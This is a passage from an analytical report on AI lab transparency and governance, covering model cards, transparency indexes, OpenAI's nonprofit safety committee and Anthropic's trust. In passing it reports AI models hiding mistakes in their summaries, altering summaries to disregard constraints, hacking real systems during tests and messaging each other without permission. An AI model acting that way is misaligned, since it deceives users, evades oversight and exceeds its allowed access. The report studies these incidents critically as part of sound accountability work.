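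xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no card at all and published one on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said soon after the launch that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, so xAI apparently had results that it did not share. OpenAI never published a separate card for GPT-4.1, which it launched in April 2025, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. That is a fair reason if the model really adds no new danger, but the reader has to take the company's word for it.

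Labs then published their cards more promptly. In November 2025, Google and xAI published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 at launch. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra was also on time. Criticism probably helped, and so may have the approach of California's disclosure law, which took effect in January 2026. But a card published on time can still omit a great deal, and the wiki is an example of what one sentence about "unintended" internet use may cover.

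### OpenAI's research on jobs

A lab can also hold back research on harms that a model can cause even when it follows its rules. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI.

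A spokesperson replied that the team rigorously studies how people use AI and how it affects the economy, including possible disruption. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also build solutions to the problems it raises.

Kwon's position is sensible up to a point, but a company that publishes problems only after it has solutions will be late to publish the ones that are hardest to solve. The evidence that OpenAI held anything back is moderate at best. Cunningham was in a position to know, but most of the other sources were anonymous, and the dispute is about a general reluctance to publish rather than any identified study. OpenAI had also published alarming work before, including its researchers' 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the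 tasks of about 80% of American workers. Settling the matter would require a list of the studies the team began, like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials.

### Why labs publish findings that embarrass them

OpenAI sometimes publishes results that outsiders could hardly have found, such as its September reports on altered summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol used its summaries to hide mistakes from the user. An unreleased model altered the summaries it relied on to continue its work, so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, according to ITPro. Financial Express notes that the company has also decided to publish such reports before fully correcting the behaviour.

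OpenAI published these reports after it had released GPT-5.6 Sol. They are unlikely to help sales, and they give users a reason to doubt a model's descriptions of its own work. OpenAI says it publishes such cases because other developers may run into the same fault and because decisions about AI need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

OpenAI also has selfish reasons to disclose faults. Employees talk to reporters, and since August the company has known that strangers can find its agents' traces on the open internet. If admitting a fault would cost a lab $1 billion in lost business and being caught hiding it would cost $3 billion, the lab should expect to lose less by admitting it whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. Von Arx and Byrd's discovery must have raised OpenAI's estimate of that chance, which may be why the September procedure followed so quickly.

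A lab also risks less by admitting a fault after another lab has done so, because it looks less like an exception and because staying silent starts to look suspicious. Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Altman and Amodei both said in September that they wanted governments to slow their rivals down as well, and a lab that wants this can even use its own bad news as an argument for it.

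OpenAI released the September reports while critics were attacking its silence about the wiki, so they are weak evidence of what it would disclose without that pressure. Nobody outside the company can tell how many similar findings it has not published. The reports may still be sincere, since the Indian Express describes the six incidents as previously unreported and researchers at a lab often want to publish what they find.

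### What the transparency scores measure

Two well-known indexes score companies on what they disclose, and both published an edition in December 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about whether they disclose information such as their training data, computing power and risk test results. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell after 2024 partly because the questions were harder and the set of companies was different. But Meta, which was scored in both 2024 and 2025, fell from 60 to 31.

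In the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades each company on its risk assessments, safety framework, governance and other areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
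| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The two trends are compatible because the indexes measure different things. A lab can raise its grade in the second index by writing a better safety framework, while lowering its score in the first by disclosing less about how it builds its models.

Neither index can give a company a lower mark for an incident that nobody has reported. One of OpenAI's models had apparently already uploaded a file to the internet to support its own citation when the experts graded the company in late 2025, but OpenAI did not find out until the following May. Assessors also cannot tell a company that has few incidents from one that does not look for them. A lab that searches its records and publishes what it finds gives assessors more to criticise than a lab that does neither, so the less careful company can get the better score when scores are based on published documents.

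## Can OpenAI's nonprofit stop the business from releasing a model?

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the business, can stop the release of a model. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the authority to halt a release and, as an internal committee, can demand evidence that outsiders never see. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the nonprofit could stop a release that managers were determined to make, because no such conflict has become public.

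### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it said it did not intend to develop commercial products and would make its research freely available, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary because its models were going to cost more than a charity could easily raise. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and its total reached more than $13 billion by 2024. In return, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, OpenAI promised Microsoft a share of future profits up to 100 times its initial investment, with anything above that cap going to the nonprofit. Microsoft could therefore earn up to $100 billion on its first $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became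 extremely profitable.

Investors then pushed for ordinary shares. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit gave money to health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise capital, and that a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded.

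OpenAI could restructure only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based, did not object. Both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from the two offices, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

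| | 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's original plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can block safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

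Investors gained ordinary shares with no limit on their value, and a route to a stock-market listing. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most work. Under the earlier deal, that access would have ended once OpenAI declared it had AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Two months after the restructure, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

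The public lost its claim on profits above the caps. Outsiders can't calculate whether the nonprofit's 26% stake makes up for this, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the caps or how many extra shares the nonprofit might receive.

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, and Fortune (2026) reported fears that the company would now give safety less weight. But OpenAI's promises to the two states matter more than the tax form, because they mention safety and a court can enforce them.

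### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to object. Delaware obtained very similar terms. A San Francisco court settles disputes over the California agreement, which neither side can end alone.

**Directors.** Only the nonprofit's board can appoint directors of the business, and it can also remove them. These powers come from a special class of stock, Class N, so the nonprofit doesn't need a majority of the ordinary shares. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of them in any twelve months. If votes follow the stakes of October 2025, the other shareholders could remove a director over the nonprofit's objection only with Microsoft's support. They could use this power to punish a cautious director, but it would be hard to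 install a reckless one because the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

On safety and security issues, directors of OpenAI's business may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. Under OpenAI's rule, a director who wants to delay a model for two months for safety reasons does not have to weigh the lost sales against the risk.

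However, the clause forbids only a reason for deciding, so a director could still vote for an early release on the grounds that the mission needs OpenAI to stay ahead of a careless rival, or needs the revenue to pay for research. That argument might be correct. The clause also names only directors and committee members, while managers make most decisions about tests and launch dates.

*Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the nonprofit's right to extra shares gives it its own motive to favour speed. But OpenAI's *Our structure* indicates that this right depends on the share price after 15 years, in 2040. A nonprofit that cared about its wealth that year would gain little from rushing one launch and could lose a great deal from a disaster.

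OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is below the risk thresholds that would normally stop its release. The committee can therefore act on a danger even if OpenAI's safety framework has no threshold for it. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. The attorney general was to receive a copy of the contract, but the public hasn't seen it.

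The SSC's chair may attend every board and committee meeting of the business. He must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, and any extra safety information they get. But management can leave the directors, and therefore the chair, uninformed. These rights would have been of limited use in November 2022, when the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

A separate, stronger clause requires the business to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other help it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this clause to borrow engineers who would look for problems that nobody had reported to it.

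The chair of the SSC cannot be a director of the business, and by October 2026 the nonprofit's board had to include at least one other member who was not a director of the business. A majority of the business's directors must be independent, but the business's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests are a problem.

The nonprofit must notify California 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The state cannot veto these changes, but it would have time to go to court.

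None of the clauses specifically requires OpenAI to report a dangerous model or an accident. Executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and provide timely information about the company's operations, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The state does not seem to have learned what it wanted to know about the Hugging Face break-in from these meetings. When California sued in November 2026, it complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

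### Two formal requests for delay

The SSC predates the agreements. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, with Sam Altman among its first members (OpenAI, 2024). *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left in September, which meant the chief executive was no longer helping to supervise his own launches. Around that time, the committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model. By February 2025, OpenAI was saying the committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025). The states therefore preserved an existing power and made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw it quietly.

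The best evidence that the committee uses this power comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. Kolter said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

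Kolter, the person best placed to know, testified under oath, and his account contradicts the idea that the SSC approves whatever management sends it. But he sits on the board of an organisation that was on trial for neglecting its mission, so he had reason to describe its oversight favourably. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long, what worried it or what the company changed in response. Kolter could have been describing anything from a three-day wait for a minor model to a two-month wait for a flagship. It is also unclear whether the two requests came before or after the 2025 agreements.

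The lack of resistance may mean that managers accept that the committee has the final word, or that the committee has only asked for delays that cost the company little. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how much the delays cost, or see a case in which management wanted to launch and the committee refused. OpenAI could publish how long each delay lasted and the general reason for it without helping an attacker.

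Delaying a product is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, as the board did with Altman in 2023, and few employees would move to Microsoft because a launch slipped by a month. The SSC can therefore probably win small conflicts. A long halt of OpenAI's most important model would be harder to impose, because it would threaten the value of employees' shares.

### What counts as safety and security

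The nonprofit's strongest rights apply only to "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The phrase clearly covers the release of a model that can break into computer networks, but it is less clear whether the SSC could object if executives moved computing power from safety research to a product, dismissed safety staff or signed a military contract. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Much of the answer is probably in two unpublished documents, the contract that gives the SSC its approval right and a September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

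The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so a committee that looked only at launches would have had nothing to review. The SSC has a wider remit, because the California agreement lets it oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment". It could presumably have demanded better monitoring or asked OpenAI to stop the tests.

Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC knew of the warning signs in May and June, or whether anyone consulted it before OpenAI resumed the tests in July. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. That is its job, but if its members knew about the earlier incidents, they are overseeing an inquiry that ought to cover their own decisions. If they didn't know, the inquiry should examine why the information never reached them.

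The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the business, so the state evidently considers the nonprofit responsible too. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it may end without a ruling on whether OpenAI has kept its 2025 promises.

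### Part-time members and no known staff

The SSC's members are directors with other jobs, and they oversee a company that at one point had about 1,200 AI agents exchanging messages without permission. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and meet representatives of the safety and security teams. Those employees know the models best, but they work for the managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to check.

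Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the business. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give money away. That month it pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year and began looking for an executive director to run its grantmaking, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By September it still had no chief executive.

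Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research. He replied that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee can supervise a laboratory without having its own, but it needs somebody who can read a test report and notice what is missing. Since the nonprofit's board has the final say on what help the business must provide, a shortage of staff would be partly the board's own fault. The nonprofit may not have asked for such staff, or it may have them without OpenAI having said so.

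### One group of people, two boards

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business. They must serve the mission and the public as nonprofit directors, but as directors of a public benefit corporation they must also consider shareholders' financial interests, except on safety and security issues. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. The overlap also helps in practice because directors who attend the business's meetings know more about it than outsiders would.

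The overlap between the two boards also weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the business's directors. If a simple majority is enough, removing one takes six of the nonprofit board's eleven votes. The two directors who sit only on that board would need four of the other nine to vote against themselves or people they work with on the business's board. The agreements' remedy is yearly training for the nine shared directors on their duties to each board, which the business's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide. The training can remind directors of those duties without giving them a reason to oppose their colleagues.

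Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the restructuring, lists several:

- Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.
- Altman and Adam D'Angelo, one of the SSC's first members, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.
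- Altman holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

The report card calls some of these deals self-dealing. The stakes alone do not prove that, since a director can declare an interest and sit out the decision. But a director with such a stake can profit from OpenAI's growth without owning OpenAI shares. The ban on weighing "any other interest" in safety decisions also covers these stakes, but it relies on directors to police themselves.

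OpenAI's most substantial response to its critics was the appointment of Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded a nonprofit working on the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Because he attends the business's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, he counts as the second separate director OpenAI needed, and it met that deadline seven weeks early.

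Christiano is well qualified to spot a weak test or an implausible reassurance. If he and Kolter disagreed with management about a model, employees and the attorneys general could not easily dismiss them as ill-informed. But he is another part-time member. When appointed, he was also a senior adviser at the US government body that evaluates frontier models, and he agreed to withdraw from its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. He could do more for the committee if he had a few full-time investigators to help him.

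### The missing report and the planned listing

OpenAI promised to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October 2026, and OpenAI appears not to have published a report by early December. The agreement sets no exact date for the first one, so OpenAI may argue that it isn't late yet. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain how the committee has used its powers, what staff the committee has and what it knew about the agents' behaviour before July. The agreement doesn't require this detail, and a report about medical grants and free ChatGPT accounts might satisfy its wording.

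The report would also be a good place to explain what happens to the nonprofit's powers when OpenAI sells shares to the public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had filed confidentially for a listing. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

Listing OpenAI's shares on the stock market would not necessarily weaken the nonprofit's legal control. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of its existing shares, the nonprofit's stake would fall from 26% to about 24%, but its Class N stock would still let it appoint every director. With some exceptions, the business also needs the nonprofit's written approval to create shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit could agree to give up these rights, and California would then have its 21 days to respond. If the nonprofit loses control, it will therefore most likely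 be because its own board agreed to it. Nine members of that board are also directors of the business.

If OpenAI went public, the SSC would find it harder to order a halt, even if it kept its rights. Today a delay can pass unnoticed, as the two that Kolter mentioned did. Investors in a listed company would probably hear about a long delay of an important model, and the share price would react within minutes. The publicity might at least reveal to outsiders when the committee had used its power, which OpenAI has so far not disclosed.

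## Can Anthropic's trust hold the company to its mission?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can only choose directors. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it cannot halt a release. If enough directors agree with the trustees, the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so the trust's power depends on how many directors it can choose. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trust has been able to fill three of the seven board seats on its own and has shared the choice of a fourth.

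### Votes without profits

Most shares give their owner both a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes of common stock that separate the two.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors, a majority of the board | No |
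| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

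The voting weight of Founder LLC's single Class F share adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes, even if Anthropic issues new Class A shares, according to the news site Libnanews. The founders own much less of the company. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 9% of the company at the offer price. Even this overstates their ownership, because it includes some shares that Dario Amodei votes but doesn't own. He holds irrevocable proxies from two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

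Amodei and the other six founders jointly control the Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to cast its votes, and any four of the seven can usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't reach a majority, for instance if six remain and split three to three, the share's votes generally follow the Class A vote. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general matter only in that case.

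### The seventh director

Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally" elects and removes the Class T directors. The qualification is needed because the trust does not fully control one of those seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which retells a CTV News story about the filing, the trust fills three seats alone. It also nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

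| Seats | Who elects the director | Who can remove the director |
|---|---|---|
| Three Class T seats | The trust | The trust |
| The seventh seat | The trust, if the nominating committee consents | The trust, if the nominating committee consents |
| Three general seats | Class A and Class F shareholders, so in practice the founders | The same shareholders |

In October 2026, the directors in general seats were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president) and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings (the co-founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former White House official) and Vas Narasimhan (who runs the drug company Novartis). The fourth board seat that the trust fills was empty.

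The founders will probably control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can veto the trust's fourth director.

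### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. The trustees have seen worrying test results and want to stop the release, but Dario Amodei wants to go ahead.

The trustees can't give Amodei orders or dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They have to persuade the directors, who must decide for themselves because they owe their duties to the company and its public benefit purpose, not to the trust. If the three directors whom the trust alone elects and the seventh director all agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three. The board could then postpone the release or replace Amodei. This might take only a few days, but the board would have to meet, because Delaware law lets directors act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing.

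If one of the trust's three directors sides with Amodei, the trust can remove that director and elect another. But before the launch, it would have to find a suitable person willing to join a divided board. Removing the director without a replacement would leave the board split three to three. A tied vote to stop a release fails, so the model would come out on schedule.

The trustees are in a weaker position if the seventh director sides with Amodei. They cannot replace her unless the nominating committee consents, and a committee under the founders' control has no reason to. The trustees would then need a vote from one of the directors in the general seats, whom the founders can replace at the next election. So the seventh director, who would owe her seat to both sides, would probably decide a real conflict.

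The trustees could also make the dispute public. A US-listed company must report a director's departure within four business days, and investors would want to know why the trust had dismissed a director shortly before a launch. The threat of this disclosure might persuade Amodei to delay the launch, although the trustees would find it hard to use the same threat twice.

All of this assumes that the trustees hear about the test results in time. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, the charter that Anthropic amended in September requires the company to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. That warning lets the trust's directors try to prevent a transfer. But for an ordinary product launch, the trustees depend on what directors and managers tell them.

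### Who can overrule the trustees

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an essay by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this power as a failsafe in case the experiment goes wrong. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats on the board.

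The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can do so together. This is presumably one of the "limited matters" on which employees vote their Class E shares. Employees who join a competitor lose those shares, Rijo reports, so they cannot take part in the vote.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could defeat the trust without a threat, by voting with the founders. The trust would survive if they refused. But most of them also own ordinary shares, so an expensive delay would give them a reason to side with the founders.

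A stockholder vote takes longer to arrange than a board meeting. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholders' meeting, and a contested vote at a large listed company usually takes weeks to arrange. The trust's directors could therefore stop a release before a vote could stop them. But they would have to expect that the founders might respond by abolishing the trust, and trustees who expect this will use their power only in the worst cases or not at all.

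### When the founders leave

The founders would eventually lose control if at least five of the seven left. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders would therefore keep control for about a year and a half after the fifth departure.

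Class A shareholders would then elect the three general directors, and the trust would keep its right to appoint directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would also split into three groups elected in different years, a structure companies once used to slow hostile takeovers. An investor who bought a large stake would need several annual elections to replace all the shareholder-elected directors.

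Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not care about its mission acquires the trust's share. The company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. But the new holder could weaken this protection by choosing directors who interpret public benefit very loosely.

### Trustees, appointments and empty seats

The trust began in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, with seats phased in as time passed and the company raised money. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic says they consult the company when they do.

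Two of the early trustees soon left because of their other work. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post, lists Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson as the three who remained. Christiano was the trustee best qualified to judge a technical safety argument, and he now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

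Later trustees came from other fields. They include Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Shah, a leader in global health who chairs the trust, described Cuéllar's background as law, governance and international affairs.

The trust was slow to fill the board. After it elected its first director, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, the board still had only four members, and the seat Luke Muehlhauser had left was vacant. In May 2025 the trust appointed Hastings. Shah praised his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). These are good reasons to appoint him, but they don't include experience in judging whether a model is dangerous.

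Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, six weeks before the listing. That left the board with three members chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and loops found that under the charter of the time the chief executive could break a tie. For at least four months, Amodei would have won any vote that split the board along those lines, and the trust could have ended this by appointing one person. The trustees may have been looking for the right candidate or waiting for the new structure, or they may have expected no disagreement. Whatever the reason, they did not act as if they might urgently need their majority.

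The trust also has a formal role in Anthropic's safety policy. Until February 2026, the policy required the board to consult the trustees about changes, so they should have had a chance to comment before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They appear not to have published a view. They may have objected and been overruled, or agreed that the promise no longer made sense. Under the new policy, they can ask for an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. This could be their most practical power, since it doesn't require a vote by the directors.

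For three years Anthropic also kept the trust's rules private. As late as 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in German by Bilanz, described a trust with great influence and undisclosed terms. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, so complaints that the trust agreement is secret are now out of date. But it blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and those targets are secret. The public therefore cannot tell whether delaying a model might cost the company some of that money, which a trustee who wanted a delay would need to know.

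The trustees also use their powers in private, so outsiders don't know what advice they have given, which test results they see, or whether they have ever asked Anthropic to postpone anything.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually worry that the trust will do too little. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's board and trust weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories include Oliver Hart, the economist who helped develop the idea of amoral drift. They object, among other things, to the loss of the promise to pause. That loss is evidence against the trust only if the trust was supposed to preserve particular promises,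 and Anthropic gave it the vaguer job of choosing good directors.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter discuss guardians who appoint themselves or one another and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They agree that such guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Such guardians answer to no one and lose nothing if they are wrong. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, Fried and Reiter find only one company that has had them, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

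When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades, the two sides settled their conflicts privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. The directors' decision cost investors money and also led to the sales they wanted to end, because in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

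Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis of 2023, when the board nearly destroyed the company's value and several safety-minded researchers later left. They prefer Anthropic's design because a supermajority of stockholders can fire the trustees. As Fortune (2026) notes, they don't think this power resolves the conflict between investors and the mission. They expect it to make the trustees more careful, and to give investors a remedy if the trustees aren't.

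Two failures among three companies are a small sample. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about twenty years before it broke down, and any private compromise that helped the mission during that time would have attracted no attention. Unilever's investors also had other grievances, including a failed bid for another company's consumer-health business in January 2022. Better-prepared guardians might avoid some of the mistakes OpenAI's directors made.

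The precedent still suggests that an announcement may achieve nothing if the company can reverse it, however firm the guardians' legal rights appear. Anthropic's trustees would have a better chance if they asked for something limited, such as a month of further tests.

Under Fried and Reiter's remedy, investors are most likely to dismiss the guardians when a safety decision is expensive, which is also when the guardians are most needed. Their paper also predates the listing. If the founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, the trustees answer to the people they are supposed to check, and investors have lost the protection that Fried and Reiter valued.

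### Mistakes the founders share

Anthropic answers its critics that somebody must be able to put the public ahead of the share price. Trustees with no financial stake can do that, and founders with a majority of votes can refuse a takeover or ignore a bad quarter. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its mission, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from theirs. The argument is sound to a point, because this structure would deal well with shareholders if they were the main danger to safety.

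But shareholders sometimes want more caution than the person in charge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* gives the example of Meta, where activist shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings for years and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so the activists could not have won. Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its leaders either, whether they want the company to hurry or to slow down.

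The founders also have money at stake. Their listed holdings average about $20 billion per founder at the offer price. If they keep their pledges to give away 80%, each will still have around $4 billion whose value depends on Anthropic's success.

Anthropic spreads control among seven people, while one person controls Meta. How much this helps depends on whether the seven make different mistakes. Suppose each founder has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their errors were independent, at least four of the seven would be wrong only about 3% of the time. If they all reasoned from the same assumptions, the figure would stay at 20%. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, have worked closely for years and share a belief that the world is safer if their company stays among the leading AI developers. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told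 CTV News that Silicon Valley has echo chambers whose leaders sincerely believe their work benefits humanity, and that someone inside one may not ask the right questions.

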